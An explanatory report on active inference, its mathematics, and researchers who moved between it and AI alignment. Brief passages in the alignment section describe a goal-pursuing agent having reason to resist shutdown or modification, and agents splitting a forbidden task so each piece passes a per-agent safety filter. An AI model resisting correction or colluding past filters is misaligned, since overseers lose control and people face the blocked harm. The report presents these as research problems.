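# Researchers who moved between active inference and AI alignment, and what they brought with them

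## What are active inference and alignment research, and what counts as moving between them?

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as one process of probabilistic inference. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend and to detect when they do not. The two fields developed separately, but researchers in both study how something with beliefs and goals comes to act on them. Since about 2018, a small number of people have moved from active inference into machine learning and alignment research, or from alignment towards active inference. Much of what they brought with them was technical.

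### Prediction, perception and action

Active inference builds on predictive processing, the view that the brain predicts its sensory input and learns from the errors. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, explains the idea in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. The brain constantly runs a model of the world, guesses what each receptor will register, and passes inward only the difference between the guess and the signal. For decades, most cognitive scientists instead pictured vision as a one-way flow, in which light hits the eye and the signal passes inward through layers that extract increasingly abstract features.

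Predictive coding is a specific algorithm of this kind. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Predictive Coding*, describe a stack of layers, each predicting the activity of the layer below. Predictions pass down and errors pass up. Each layer settles on a compromise between the prediction from above and the error from below. The network learns more slowly, through changes in the connections between layers. The idea goes back to a 1982 model of the retina, but it became influential after Rao and Ballard's small simulated network reproduced a puzzling behaviour of some cells in the visual system in 1999. These cells fire when a bar ends just outside the patch of the visual field they cover, but not when the bar continues. A cell that only collected signals from its own patch would respond the same way in both cases. In the network, a higher layer predicts that the bar will continue, and the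 cell fires when that prediction fails.

Active inference extends predictive processing to action. Kulveit's example is reaching for a cup of tea. The brain predicts that the hand will be holding the cup in a few seconds. The hand is empty, so there is a prediction error, which the brain can remove either by revising the prediction or by moving the hand until the prediction comes true.

Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, work out what this would mean for the nerves. (Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, is the theory's main architect.) Motor cortex is conventionally thought to send commands to the muscles. They propose that it instead sends a prediction of what the arm would feel like if it were already moving towards the cup. Circuits in the spinal cord compare that prediction with signals from the muscles, and the mismatch drives the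 motor neurons through the same kind of reflex arc that makes a knee jerk. The movement then makes the prediction true, whereas the visual system would have revised the prediction. Their evidence is anatomical. The nerve fibres descending from motor cortex resemble those that carry predictions down through the visual system, which would be odd if they carried commands. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, since it shows the type of connection but not the message it carries.

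In Parr, Ramstead and Friston's *Priors and proprioceptive predictions* (2025), the brain's confidence in a prediction, called precision, also multiplies the effect of prediction error on the muscle. Too much precision exaggerates the reflex, as doctors see after damage to the fibres descending from motor cortex.

### Variational free energy

Friston's most general claim, the free energy principle, is that one can describe any system that persists as minimising a quantity called variational free energy. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with a fish. A living fish is nearly always in water, so being out of water is a very improbable state for it, and one it will not survive for long. Organisms must avoid such states to survive. They cannot directly calculate how improbable their situation is, so they reduce variational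 free energy, which they can calculate.

The free energy principle is a piece of mathematics, so no experiment could refute it, as its entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science acknowledges. Experiments can refute particular models that researchers build with it. The LessWrong wiki page on the principle makes the same distinction and treats predictive processing and active inference as testable proposals about how brains in particular minimise free energy.

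The quantity itself needs four ingredients. An observation is *o*, and the hidden state of the world that produced it is *x*. The agent has a generative model *p(o,x)*, which assigns a probability to every combination of the two, and a current belief *q(x)* about the hidden state. Bayes' rule gives the ideal belief, *p(x|o)*, but working it out usually means summing over every possible state of the world. Variational free energy avoids the sum:

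$$F = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(x) - \ln p(o,x)] = \mathrm{KL}[q(x)\,\|\,p(x|o)] - \ln p(o)$$

The agent can compute the first form, because it contains only the belief and the model. $\mathbb{E}_q$ is an average over hidden states, weighted by how strongly the agent believes in each. The term $-\ln p(o,x)$ is large when the agent favours explanations that are improbable under the model. The term $\ln q(x)$ penalises certainty, so concentrating belief on one state reduces the total only if it lowers the other term by more than the penalty.

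The second form, which follows from writing *p(o,x)* as *p(x|o)p(o)*, shows what minimising *F* achieves. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the current belief is from the ideal one, and is zero only when the two agree. The other term, $-\ln p(o)$, is the surprisal, which measures how improbable the observation is under the model. Because the divergence is never negative, *F* is an upper bound on the surprisal.

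In an example with invented numbers, the agent's model gives a 90% prior probability that its hand is holding a warm cup. The agent feels warmth 90% of the time when the hand is holding the cup and 10% of the time when the hand is empty. Right now it feels no warmth.

| Situation | Belief that the hand holds the cup | Divergence | Surprisal | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warmth, belief not yet updated | 90% | 0.37 | 1.71 | 2.08 |
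| No warmth, belief updated | 50% | 0 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Hand grasps the cup and feels warmth | 99% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Hand stays empty, prior lowered to 10% | 1% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Perception takes the agent from the first row to the second by removing the divergence. It does not change the surprisal, which depends only on the model and on what the hand feels. To lower the surprisal, the agent has to get a different observation (the third row) or change its model (the fourth).

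If all the probabilities are bell curves and the belief is a single best guess, *F* reduces to a sum of squared prediction errors, weighted by precision, plus terms that do not depend on the guess. Millidge and colleagues show that reducing this sum step by step gives predictive coding. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) identifies *F* as the negative of the "evidence lower bound", a standard objective in machine learning, so someone trained in active inference already knows part of the mathematics of machine learning. For planning, the theory uses a different quantity, expected free energy, which scores plans on both preferred outcomes and expected information gain.

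### How a prediction becomes a goal

The last two rows of the table end at the same number because picking up the tea and ceasing to expect any tea reduce free energy equally well. Kulveit makes this point on AXRP, saying that an active inference system left alone would explore a little and then try to make its surroundings predictable, with no drive towards anything useful for survival.

The standard remedy is a fixed prior, a belief that evidence does not revise. The usual example is body temperature. If a person's temperature drops, the brain keeps expecting the temperature set by evolution, so the person can reduce the error only by acting to get warm. Further goals can develop from this one through ordinary learning. In Kulveit's example, someone has learned that they usually wear a sweater at ten degrees, so they predict that they will pick one up on the way to the door, and that prediction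 leads them to do it. Kulveit considers "fixed prior" an unfortunate name, since evidence normally does change a prior.

Buckley and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a very simple agent. The agent is on a line with a heat source at one point, and in its model, its temperature tends towards 4. It starts at a temperature of 20 and cannot move for the first part of the run. If it weights its senses far more heavily than its model, it estimates the temperature correctly. If it weights both equally, its estimate falls between the true temperature and the desired one, so the goal has an unwanted side effect of distorting its perception. Once it can move, it travels away from the heat until it senses a temperature of 4, and its senses and model no longer conflict.

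Someone has to supply the fixed priors in an artificial agent. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, observe that active inference tries to do without reward, the score that a reinforcement learning system learns to maximise, and uses prior preferences instead. Yet researchers who test such agents in reinforcement learning environments commonly define the preferred observation as a high reward, which reintroduces reward. They write that how to specify preferences has had "hardly any attention", and their experiment suggests that it matters. They compared four agents in a simple grid world, giving each a hard or a soft goal, with or without intermediate goals. The agents with intermediate goals performed best at the task but learned less about how their world worked.

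### Alignment research and three of its branches

Specifying what an agent should want is also one of the oldest problems in alignment. The first problem in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a list of the field's core difficulties, is that human values are complicated and depend on context, and a small mistake in writing them down could be catastrophic. The second is corrigibility, meaning an agent's willingness to let people shut it down or modify it. An agent pursuing a goal has a reason to resist shutdown and modification. A fixed prior raises both problems, since it is a goal that someone had to choose and that the agent will not give up in the face of evidence.

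Agent foundations is the mathematical branch of alignment research, which studies what agents, goals and beliefs are. *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes the hope for something like Newton's *Principia*, a formal account of agency that would let people answer questions about how agents may act and how to build them safely. The work is mostly proof, and *Agent foundations*, a first-person account, describes reading mathematics books and trying to prove theorems without ever feeling the need for an experiment. Active inference looks most like a competitor to this branch of alignment because it already offers equations for what an agent is. Kulveit, who wants something like a "physics of agency", is sympathetic to the ambition but less sure that the free energy principle can explain everything its proponents want it to.

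Interpretability is the study of what a trained network computes internally. Some researchers want to reverse-engineer networks completely. Others, whom the same review describes under *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), use lighter tools on specific safety problems such as finding hidden goals. These tools include probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from the network's internal activity, and steering vectors, which researchers add to that activity to change what the network does. The free energy principle has little direct use here, though experience working out what a complicated network represents may be more useful.

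The third branch studies systems of many agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants evaluations for dangerous abilities that a group has but its individual members lack. For example, several agents might split up a forbidden task so that each piece passes a safety filter that checks one agent at a time. A related topic is hierarchical agency, where the parts of an agent are themselves agents, such as the staff of a firm.

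### Where the two communities publish and meet

Active inference has the institutions of an ordinary academic field. Its papers appear in journals such as *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, *Entropy* and *Physics of Life Reviews*. Its main meeting, the International Workshop on Active Inference (IWAI), publishes peer-reviewed proceedings with Springer. *6th International Workshop on Active Inference*, the website for the 2025 meeting in Montreal, lists editions back to 2020. Lanillos (2026) writes in the call for papers for the seventh meeting that IWAI began as a workshop attached to a machine-learning conference and later became a separate event. The seventh meeting is scheduled for Madrid on 14–16 October 2026. The call lists twelve topics, including neuroeconomics and autonomous driving but not alignment, though the organisers welcome papers on anything related to active inference. There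 are also less formal events, such as the mainly online symposium that the Active Inference Institute's *June 2026 Newsletter* (2026) announced for 12–13 November.

Alignment researchers publish much of their work as posts on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers criticise it in public comments instead of referee reports. They also write conventional machine-learning papers and hold workshops around the big machine-learning conferences. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, a summary by the non-profit FAR.AI, reports that more than 300 researchers met on 1–2 December 2025, just before the NeurIPS conference. Not everyone is content with the informal style. In the dialogue *What's next for the field of agent foundations*, MacDermott asks whether agent foundations, a branch of alignment research, should start to look more like a normal academic field.

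A neuroscientist who moves into alignment may stop publishing in journals but keep writing at the same rate on a forum, so a list of their journal articles would make it look as if they had stopped writing.

### What counts as a move

A move is a change in the main problem a person works on. The evidence for a move is the person's jobs, publications, and own account of it. None of these is always enough. A job at an AI company may have nothing to do with alignment, publications can appear a year or more after the work, and people tend to describe their reasons more neatly in hindsight. The evidence is strongest when all three agree.

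An active inference researcher who writes a paper with an alignment researcher and then returns to their old problem has not moved between the fields. Neither has someone who only borrows a concept, for example from the Alignment Forum's short page explaining active inference as a generalisation of predictive processing. Reinventing a concept is a weaker connection than borrowing one. Kulveit argues that alignment writers who described language models as "simulators" or predictive systems were largely reinventing ideas that active inference already had, under new names.

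Researchers who go from alignment towards active inference are harder to classify, because they often keep alignment as their main problem and change the theory they apply to it. By the definition above, this is a turn towards active inference rather than a full move, and counting it as a departure from alignment would be misleading.

Some of the relevant people trained in neighbouring parts of computational neuroscience and never worked on active inference itself. This report includes them because they share much of the background, such as probabilistic models of the brain and often predictive coding. They need a separate label because any success they have in interpretability may be evidence that neuroscience training is valuable, but it is very weak evidence about the free energy principle.

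## Who moved, in which direction, and what reasons did they give?

Enough public information exists to trace four people's careers. Beren Millidge worked on active inference for his PhD, took a job in alignment in 2022, and left the next year to start a company that builds AI models. Jan Kulveit moved from alignment towards active inference. Fernando Rosas came to AI safety from complexity science and computational neuroscience. Roman Leventov works on active inference and alignment together.

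| Person | Training and earlier work | Destination | Direction | Date | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beren Millidge | PhD at Edinburgh, visitor at Sussex, postdoc at Oxford | Conjecture, then Apollo Research, then Zyphra | Active inference to alignment, then to building models | September 2022, then July 2023 | Co-founder and chief scientist, Zyphra (2026) |
| Jan Kulveit | Research fellow, Future of Humanity Institute | Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS), Prague | Alignment, turning towards active inference | By December 2023 | Principal investigator, ACS (May 2024) |
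| Fernando Rosas | Mathematics and engineering, then complexity science and computational neuroscience | AI safety research | Neighbouring field to alignment | Exact date unknown | XOR Labs; assistant professor, Sussex (current profile) |
| Roman Leventov | Not established | Independent research, Gaia Consortium | Works on both | Exact date unknown | Independent researcher (latest dated post June 2025) |

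### How Millidge came to active inference

Millidge documented his reasons far more fully than the others did. In *My PhD experience* (2023), he reconstructs his PhD month by month from a diary. He wrote most of the account in 2021, around the time he finished his thesis, and added reflections in 2023, when he was working in alignment.

He studied psychology, philosophy and linguistics at Oxford from 2013 to 2016 without learning to program. He worried that his degree was impractical, so he enrolled on a master's course in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh. He hoped to apply what he knew about the brain to artificial systems, a hope he later called "an exceptionally naive belief".

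Millidge came across predictive coding and the free energy principle in 2017, while avoiding his dissertation, a neural network model of autistic savants. The project was his fifth choice, after the supervisors of the other four turned him down. He rebuilt the dissertation around the new ideas and won a prize for it. His supervisor, Richard Shillcock, then offered him a PhD place, which he accepted after applying for jobs for two weeks and getting no interviews.

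He didn't plan to work on active inference in his PhD either. In the first year or so he tried to start a company, analysed eye-tracking data and simulated how seals imitate each other's calls. In November 2018 he still had nothing publishable. He decided to concentrate on predictive coding and the free energy principle because nothing else had held his interest for so long.

Millidge did not finish his first publishable paper, on active inference with deep neural networks, until June 2019. He had already emailed Christopher Buckley at Sussex about some mathematics he could not follow. After he sent Buckley the paper, the Sussex group invited him to give a talk, and he then spent 2020 with them in Brighton, working closely with Buckley and Alexander Tschantz, another PhD student. Millidge attributes nearly all the success of his PhD to this visit.

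In a separate retrospective on active inference, Millidge writes that the theory attracted him because it seemed to address some shortcomings of standard reinforcement learning that he found intellectually unsatisfying. This probably explains why he stayed with it, but the diary suggests that chance had a lot to do with how he started.

### Why he left

His disappointment with active inference began well before he left. In January 2020, his first month at Sussex, he and Buckley tried to derive expected free energy from a more basic quantity, and after about two weeks they concluded that the derivation did not work. He also came to think that active inference was too close to reinforcement learning to add much in practice.

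Neither conclusion led Millidge to alignment. In autumn 2020 he had two offers. Entrepreneur First, a programme that helps people found companies, would have invested £80,000 for 10% of his company. Rafal Bogacz, a neuroscientist at Oxford, offered him a postdoctoral job on predictive coding. Millidge chose Oxford, partly because he thought the investment terms were terrible and partly because he still had high hopes for predictive coding, which he thought might explain how the brain learns. He first moved from active inference to a neighbouring topic in neuroscience, and took his first alignment job more than two and a half years after the failed derivation.

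Millidge's thesis also continued work in the field, applying methods inspired by the free energy principle to machine learning and neuroscience (Millidge, 2021). Friston was the external examiner, and Millidge passed with no corrections.

Meanwhile, he was getting interested in large language models. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, and by October he was spending most of his time playing with it and reading about transformers, the type of network behind it. He also discovered EleutherAI, an online group of volunteers building open language models. He followed their discussions but didn't dare to join in, which he later called a major mistake.

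Millidge had been reading LessWrong since 2013, and he already thought that AI was important and potentially dangerous before he started his master's course. He knew of alignment before he had heard of the free energy principle, so he did not discover it after becoming disillusioned with neuroscience. He writes that he only got over his fear of posting on LessWrong when posting there became part of his job.

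The reasons he gave in 2023 were mostly about academia. He thought he had stayed too long, and that the breakthroughs in machine learning came from a few companies with the resources to make them. He had often felt close to a big discovery in neuroscience but never made one, and he no longer expected predictive coding to lead to one. He wanted his work to have an impact and believed that what he had learned would be useful in AI safety. He was still fond of academic life, which he called a good environment to mature in.

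Many of these reasons would apply equally to someone leaving vision science or linguistics. The one most specific to his field is that predictive coding and active inference had not proved vital to progress in AI, as he had hoped they would. He dates that part of the post to 2021, which would mean he gave up this hope within months of starting at Oxford, but he edited the post later, so the date is a little uncertain. He does not explain why he chose alignment over an ordinary machine-learning job, or why he chose Conjecture. His old interest in alignment probably mattered, but this is an inference from his reading habits.

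### Conjecture, Apollo Research and Zyphra

According to his CV, Millidge started as a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford in April 2021. In February 2022 he also joined VERSES, a company that develops AI based on active inference, as a senior research scientist, and consulted on vision, robotics and logistics. Both jobs ended in September 2022, when he became head of research at Conjecture, an alignment company in London. There he managed four full-time researchers and two interns, who worked mainly on the interpretability of language models.

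In May 2023 he left to co-found Apollo Research with three others. The London organisation tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception. He helped raise its first money and hire its first staff, then left in July. He had worked full-time in alignment for about ten months.

In his CV, he writes that he left Apollo to start Zyphra but doesn't explain why. He had long wanted to found a company, though. He tried in 2017–18, made plans again in 2020, and described taking the Oxford job as putting the idea off for a few years. He published this account in April 2023, before Zyphra existed, so he didn't write it to justify the new company after the fact. Still, plans from his PhD years are weak evidence about a decision in 2023, and he may have had other reasons.

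Millidge's publication list is misleading about these years. Someone going only by the papers would think he was still an active inference researcher in 2024 and might miss his time in alignment. Of the 17 items on his CV for 2022, three are about interpretability. Of the 14 for 2024, half are Zyphra's work on language models and half are on neuroscience, active inference and related theory. One of the latter, a study led by Conor Heins of collective behaviour in animals, had been under way since April 2020.

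Millidge is still at Zyphra. He says on his website that he leads the technical teams. AMD, which makes the chips Zyphra trains on, called him Zyphra's co-founder and chief scientist in 2026. He also co-wrote a paper on model memory that Zyphra announced in March 2026.

Zyphra has described its mission as developing "human-aligned superintelligence", but its recent research is mostly about making models faster and cheaper. In October and November 2026, it published work on faster attention (the part of a model that relates each word to earlier ones), running models efficiently on AMD chips, and reducing the traffic between chips during training. So Millidge now works mainly on building models. He still lists alignment among the subjects of his blog, and in his retrospective he argues that alignment researchers underrate the Bayesian view of action.

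### Kulveit's turn towards active inference

Kulveit was already working on alignment when he took up active inference. He had been a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied existential risk, and after leaving he founded ACS at Charles University in Prague. By December 2023 he had co-written a paper comparing language models with active inference agents. On AXRP in May 2024, he named four collaborators in the group. They were dividing most of their time between a theory, inspired by active inference, of agents with limited reasoning ability and experiments in which language models negotiate with each other.

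He uses active inference because of his interest in alignment. He thinks the "physics of agency" he hopes for would give people a better chance of aligning AI systems than a lot of heuristics and practical experience. He also wants mathematics that can describe agents made of other agents. He considers active inference a better starting point for this than the alternatives, though he does not claim that his group has succeeded.

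Millidge calls the mathematics of active inference convoluted, and Kulveit calls the presentation in many of the original papers horrible. Kulveit does not take this as strong evidence that the theory is wrong, and compares the field to physics in the 1920s, when people were still working out which versions of quantum mechanics were equivalent. Millidge had hoped the theory would lead to better learning algorithms, which he could test within months. Kulveit wants a language for describing agents, and it may take much longer to find out whether active inference can provide one.

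### Rosas and Leventov

Fernando Rosas came to AI safety after working in several other fields. His biography on the website of the Orpheus Instituut, a Belgian music research centre, lists degrees in music composition (2002) and mathematics (2006) and a doctorate in engineering (2012), all from the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile. He then held research posts in Belgium, Taiwan and London. According to his profile at MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, he worked first on communications networks and then on complexity science and computational neuroscience, and "recently shifted his research fully to AI safety".

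The profile does not date the shift or give a reason for it. An older University of Sussex staff list is consistent with a shift, since it lists his interests as complexity, emergence, time-series analysis and computational neuroscience and does not mention AI safety. The best evidence for the shift is his current work. MATS reports that he has a grant from ARIA, a British government research agency, to develop world models for testing AI agents before deployment. He also works with PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers on biological and social systems into AI safety. Nora Ammann, one of its founders, has been a member of Kulveit's group.

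Unlike Millidge, Rosas kept his university post when he changed subject. His forum profile now lists XOR Labs first, followed by an assistant professorship at Sussex and fellowships at Oxford and Imperial College. His recent forum posts include one on where an agent's beliefs and desires come from. That question is close to active inference, but his background is in neighbouring fields, so his move is not evidence that active inference researchers are turning to alignment.

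Leventov's direction is the hardest to determine. He describes himself on LessWrong as an independent researcher, blogger and philosopher who studies intelligence and agency, "esp. Active Inference", as well as alignment and ethics. His Effective Altruism Forum profile lists ethics, AI safety and the effects of AI. Neither profile shows which subject he took up first or why he combined them.

Leventov is also a founding member of the Gaia Consortium, which aims to build a decentralised system that people around the world could use to understand events and make decisions together. Active inference researchers helped develop the design. His posts on the Effective Altruism Forum include one on alignment as a translation problem, from February 2024, and one on personal AI agents, from June 2025. They show a continuing interest in AI safety but don't establish when any move took place.

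### People who stayed in the field

Tschantz is the most useful comparison with Millidge. They worked together at Sussex in 2020 and co-wrote, with Buckley, the paper that questioned the derivation of expected free energy. Tschantz also co-wrote the papers relating active inference to reinforcement learning. Yet Millidge's CV includes a 2024 paper on designing "ecosystems of intelligence" that Tschantz wrote with Friston and others, and Buckley still runs a laboratory at Sussex that works on active inference. All three knew the same results, so the results cannot be the whole reason Millidge left.

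Conor Heins, Lancelot Da Costa and Maxwell Ramstead also kept working on the theory. Heins led the development of pymdp, a software library for active inference, in 2022. Ramstead was the lead author of a 2023 paper on "Bayesian mechanics", and his co-authors included Heins and Da Costa, who both also worked on the 2024 animal behaviour study. These papers are much better evidence of what the three were studying than of where they work now.

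Companies have also let people keep working on active inference after leaving the university. VERSES employed Millidge for a few months, and it has also paid for research inside universities. *The research team*, from the Buckley Lab, lists a PhD student whom the company funds to study the free energy principle and predictive coding.

Innocenti, another member of that laboratory, followed Millidge's path as far as Oxford. His *PhD Reflections* (2025) describes a PhD on the theory of predictive coding, after which he joined Bogacz's group. He was particularly struck by a paper from the group, almost certainly co-written by Millidge, which argued that predictive coding has advantages over backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. By the time Innocenti arrived, Millidge had stopped expecting a breakthrough from this line of work.

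Some predictive coding researchers have published with Zyphra, a company that builds AI models. Nicholas Alonso wrote a theoretical paper with Millidge in 2022 on inference learning, the way predictive coding networks learn. In June 2024 Zyphra announced a paper by Alonso, Millidge and two others on long-term memory for conversational agents. James Whittington, whose work on predictive coding and backpropagation Millidge had studied during his PhD, co-authored several of Zyphra's language model papers in 2024. Neither case is a move into alignment, and being an author on a company's paper does not prove that someone worked there.

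### The moves that nobody can see

This list depends on what people chose to publish. Millidge kept a diary for years and put much of it online, so his doubts can be dated almost to the month. Rosas's change of subject takes up one sentence of a profile. The list would miss someone who left predictive coding for a safety team at a large AI company and published nothing about it, or someone who considered alignment and decided against it.

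The list therefore over-represents people who write on LessWrong and similar sites, who are probably more attached to the alignment community than the average person who moved. It also gives no way to estimate the total number of moves. Millidge read LessWrong for years without posting, and if he had gone straight from Oxford to a job that did not involve writing in public, there might be no public record of his interest in alignment.

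## What did active inference researchers conclude about their own framework before some of them left?

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley together wrote much of the field's internal criticism between 2019 and 2021. They first tried to make the theory work on bigger problems. When that went well, they had to explain what the theory offered that reinforcement learning did not, which led them to examine the theory's foundations.

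### Neural networks in place of tables

When Millidge began his PhD, active inference agents could handle only toy problems, mostly grid worlds in which an agent moves between squares. Their generative models were tables, one giving the probability of moving from each state to every other state under each action, and another giving the probability of each observation in each state. Tables make inference nearly exact, but they grow quickly. A grid of 100 squares with four actions needs 40,000 transition probabilities, and a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has more than 10³⁰ possible forms.

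Millidge and Tschantz replaced the tables with neural networks, which estimate these probabilities instead of storing each one. According to Millidge, the new agents could learn small reinforcement learning tasks about as well as ordinary deep reinforcement learning agents.

He had set out to do this, but later called his original thinking about scaling "fundamentally misguided". The tables had caused the limit, not the theory, and a reinforcement learning system built on the same tables would have had the same limit. Once both approaches used neural networks, it was no longer obvious why they should behave differently.

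Some researchers still work with small, structured models. Millidge thinks this is worthwhile because such models allow more efficient inference than training one large unstructured network. Progress has been slow, though. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) tested a new planning method on two small mazes and on DoorKey-8x8, a standard grid world that they describe as beyond the reach of existing active inference methods that use tables.

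### Two ways to encode a reward

Reinforcement learning has a Bayesian version of its own, control as inference. Instead of searching for the actions that earn the most reward, one asks what the agent probably did, supposing that it acted optimally. To put the question in terms of probability, the modeller adds a variable *O*, which equals 1 if the agent acted optimally at a given moment, and ties it to the reward *r*:

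$$p(O=1\,|\,x,a) \propto \exp(r(x,a))$$

Here *x* is the state of the world and *a* is the action. The logarithm of this probability is the reward plus a constant, so actions that earn more reward make optimality more probable.

Active inference does without the extra variable and puts the goal into the agent's expectations about outcomes:

$$\tilde p(o) \propto \exp(r(o))$$

The tilde marks a biased distribution, in which the agent expects the outcomes it prefers. As before, taking the logarithm recovers the reward. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) wrote out both objectives in full and compared them term by term.

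| | Control as inference | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Where the reward enters | An added "optimality" variable | A biased prior over outcomes |
| Pursuit of reward | Maximise expected reward | The same |
| Choice of actions | Stay close to a prior over actions | The same |
| Hidden states | Prefer states that produce clear observations | Prefer observations that reveal the hidden state |
| Resulting exploration | Random | Directed at what the agent doesn't know |

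In control as inference, exploration comes from the term that keeps the agent's actions close to a prior. If the prior gives every action the same probability, the agent acts as randomly as the pursuit of reward allows. This helps it find something new by chance, but it is a slow way to search a large environment.

The two objectives do not match exactly, but Millidge and colleagues made them match with a small change. They moved the bias from the prior over outcomes, $\tilde p(o)$, to the likelihood, $\tilde p(o|x)$, which is the probability of an outcome given the state. This removed the information-gain term and left exactly the control-as-inference objective for problems in which the agent can see the state directly. The term disappears because, by Bayes' rule, the likelihood equals the prior over outcomes multiplied by *p(x|o)/p(x)*, and the average logarithm of that ratio is the information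 gain. The two objectives therefore differ only in which part of the generative model encodes the goal.

The difference also tends to shrink as the agent gains experience. Once it has learned a predictable environment well, it has little left to find out, and both methods end up maximising reward.

Treating action as inference has a known problem, which Nuijten and colleagues describe as optimistic inference. Suppose an agent asks what it probably did, given that it became rich. Buying a lottery ticket is a good answer, because the question already assumes the ticket won. Researchers in control as inference usually prevent this by fixing the agent's beliefs about how the world responds to its actions, so it can't assume good luck.

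A disadvantage of active inference is that the same model has to describe the world and express the agent's goal, so the goal can distort the description. In the simple temperature-seeking agent of Buckley and colleagues, for example, the goal distorted the agent's estimate of the temperature. Control as inference avoids this by keeping the goal in a separate variable, so the model of the world stays accurate. Researchers who think of perception and action as one continuous process regard the mixing as a strength, but it is probably a drawback for an engineer who wants to check what a system believes.

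*Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) supports the comparison by deriving an equivalent formulation of active inference from optimal control with hidden states. Some work in the field now takes the connection for granted. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), for example, introduces active inference as a form of control as inference and adds that it needs no explicit reward function. The notation does not include one, but a distribution over preferred observations serves the same purpose.

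LessWrong's wiki entry on the free energy principle also repeats the result, describing active inference as formally equivalent to the control-as-inference version of reinforcement learning. It cites the 2020 paper by Millidge, Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, so it is evidence that the result reached alignment readers, but not independent confirmation of it. The entry also makes a stronger claim than the paper, which found exact equivalence only for the altered version of active inference. Millidge has since called the two frameworks "essentially isomorphic", adding that reinforcement learning methods could just as well be regarded as a subset of active inference. He sees little practical importance in the result either way, since algorithms can be moved freely between the frameworks.

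### Where expected free energy comes from

If directed exploration is the main thing that active inference adds, a lot depends on where it comes from. Its source is expected free energy, which scores a plan *π* as follows:

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\ln q(x|\pi) - \ln \tilde p(o,x)]$$

The average runs over the states and observations that the agent predicts if it follows the plan. The belief *q(x|π)* is what the agent expects about the hidden state before it makes the observation, and *q(x|o)* is what it will believe afterwards. If the biased model combines the preferred outcomes with ordinary inference about states, so that $\tilde p(o,x) = \tilde p(o)\,q(x|o)$, the score splits in two:

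$$G(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}[\ln \tilde p(o)] - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}[q(x|o)\,\|\,q(x|\pi)]$$

The first term is low when the plan leads to preferred outcomes. The second is the expected information gain, meaning how much the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs. It is subtracted, so a plan from which the agent expects to learn more gets a lower score, which is better.

The T-maze is a standard test of whether an agent will seek information. A reward is in either the left or the right arm, with equal probability, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which. Seeing the cue takes the agent from 50% confidence to certainty, an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69. Expected free energy counts this gain, so the agent has a reason to look at the cue even if it has no preference about seeing it. An agent that scored each step only by its preferences would not have that reason.

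Active inference researchers saw this as a major advantage, because the exploration bonus that people often add by hand in reinforcement learning seemed to follow from the free energy principle. The usual argument was that an organism must minimise free energy, so it must expect its future actions to do so too, and since the future is uncertain, it must minimise *expected* free energy.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, found a gap in this argument. It assumes that expected free energy is what one gets by projecting variational free energy into the future. They did the projection themselves, keeping the original formula and averaging over observations that the agent has not made yet. They called the result the free energy of the future:

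$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\ln q(x|o) - \ln \tilde p(o,x)]$$

It differs from expected free energy in only one place. Variational free energy contains the agent's belief *after* an observation, and so does the free energy of the future. Expected free energy contains the belief from *before* the observation. Subtracting one formula from the other leaves exactly the information gain:

$$G(\pi) = \mathrm{FEF}(\pi) - \text{information gain}$$

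Expected free energy includes an exploration bonus because its inventors defined it using a term that produces one, whereas reinforcement learning researchers add the bonus openly.

The two quantities also relate differently to surprisal, which the free energy principle says organisms must keep low. The free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprisal (measured against the agent's preferred outcomes), so minimising it holds surprisal down. Expected free energy is a lower bound when the agent's inference is accurate, so minimising it doesn't guarantee low surprisal.

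Millidge and colleagues go further and argue that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would avoid information. This depends on how one writes the biased model. If the bias is in the likelihood, the agent is penalised for learning. If one uses the same biased model as in the formula for *G* above, the information terms cancel, and the agent is merely indifferent to the cue in the T-maze. Indifference is enough to support their main conclusion, because an indifferent agent has no drive to explore either.

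They did not object to using expected free energy as a practical objective, and they noted that their analysis covered only discrete time, so a better justification might exist in continuous time. They also proposed a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which measures the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it desires. It includes the same information gain as expected free energy, but it becomes ordinary variational free energy once an observation has arrived. An agent could therefore use one quantity for both perception and planning, which expected free energy does not allow. Millidge later judged the existing derivations more harshly, writing that they were either incorrect or largely assumed their conclusion.

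### Later derivations of expected free energy

Some later work does not address this criticism. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) still defines expected free energy as the variational free energy that an agent expects under a plan, the definition that Millidge and his colleagues rejected. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) proves that two common ways of writing expected free energy are equal, but this does not explain why an agent should minimise it, and the paper refers readers elsewhere for the motivation.

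*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) describes an alternative that starts from physics. It considers a system settling into a steady state, the long-run pattern of states it tends to occupy. The steady-state distribution serves as the preferences, and expected free energy is an upper bound on surprisal until the system reaches the steady state. This gives expected free energy a basis, but only for systems that have such a steady state and meet the other conditions of the free energy principle.

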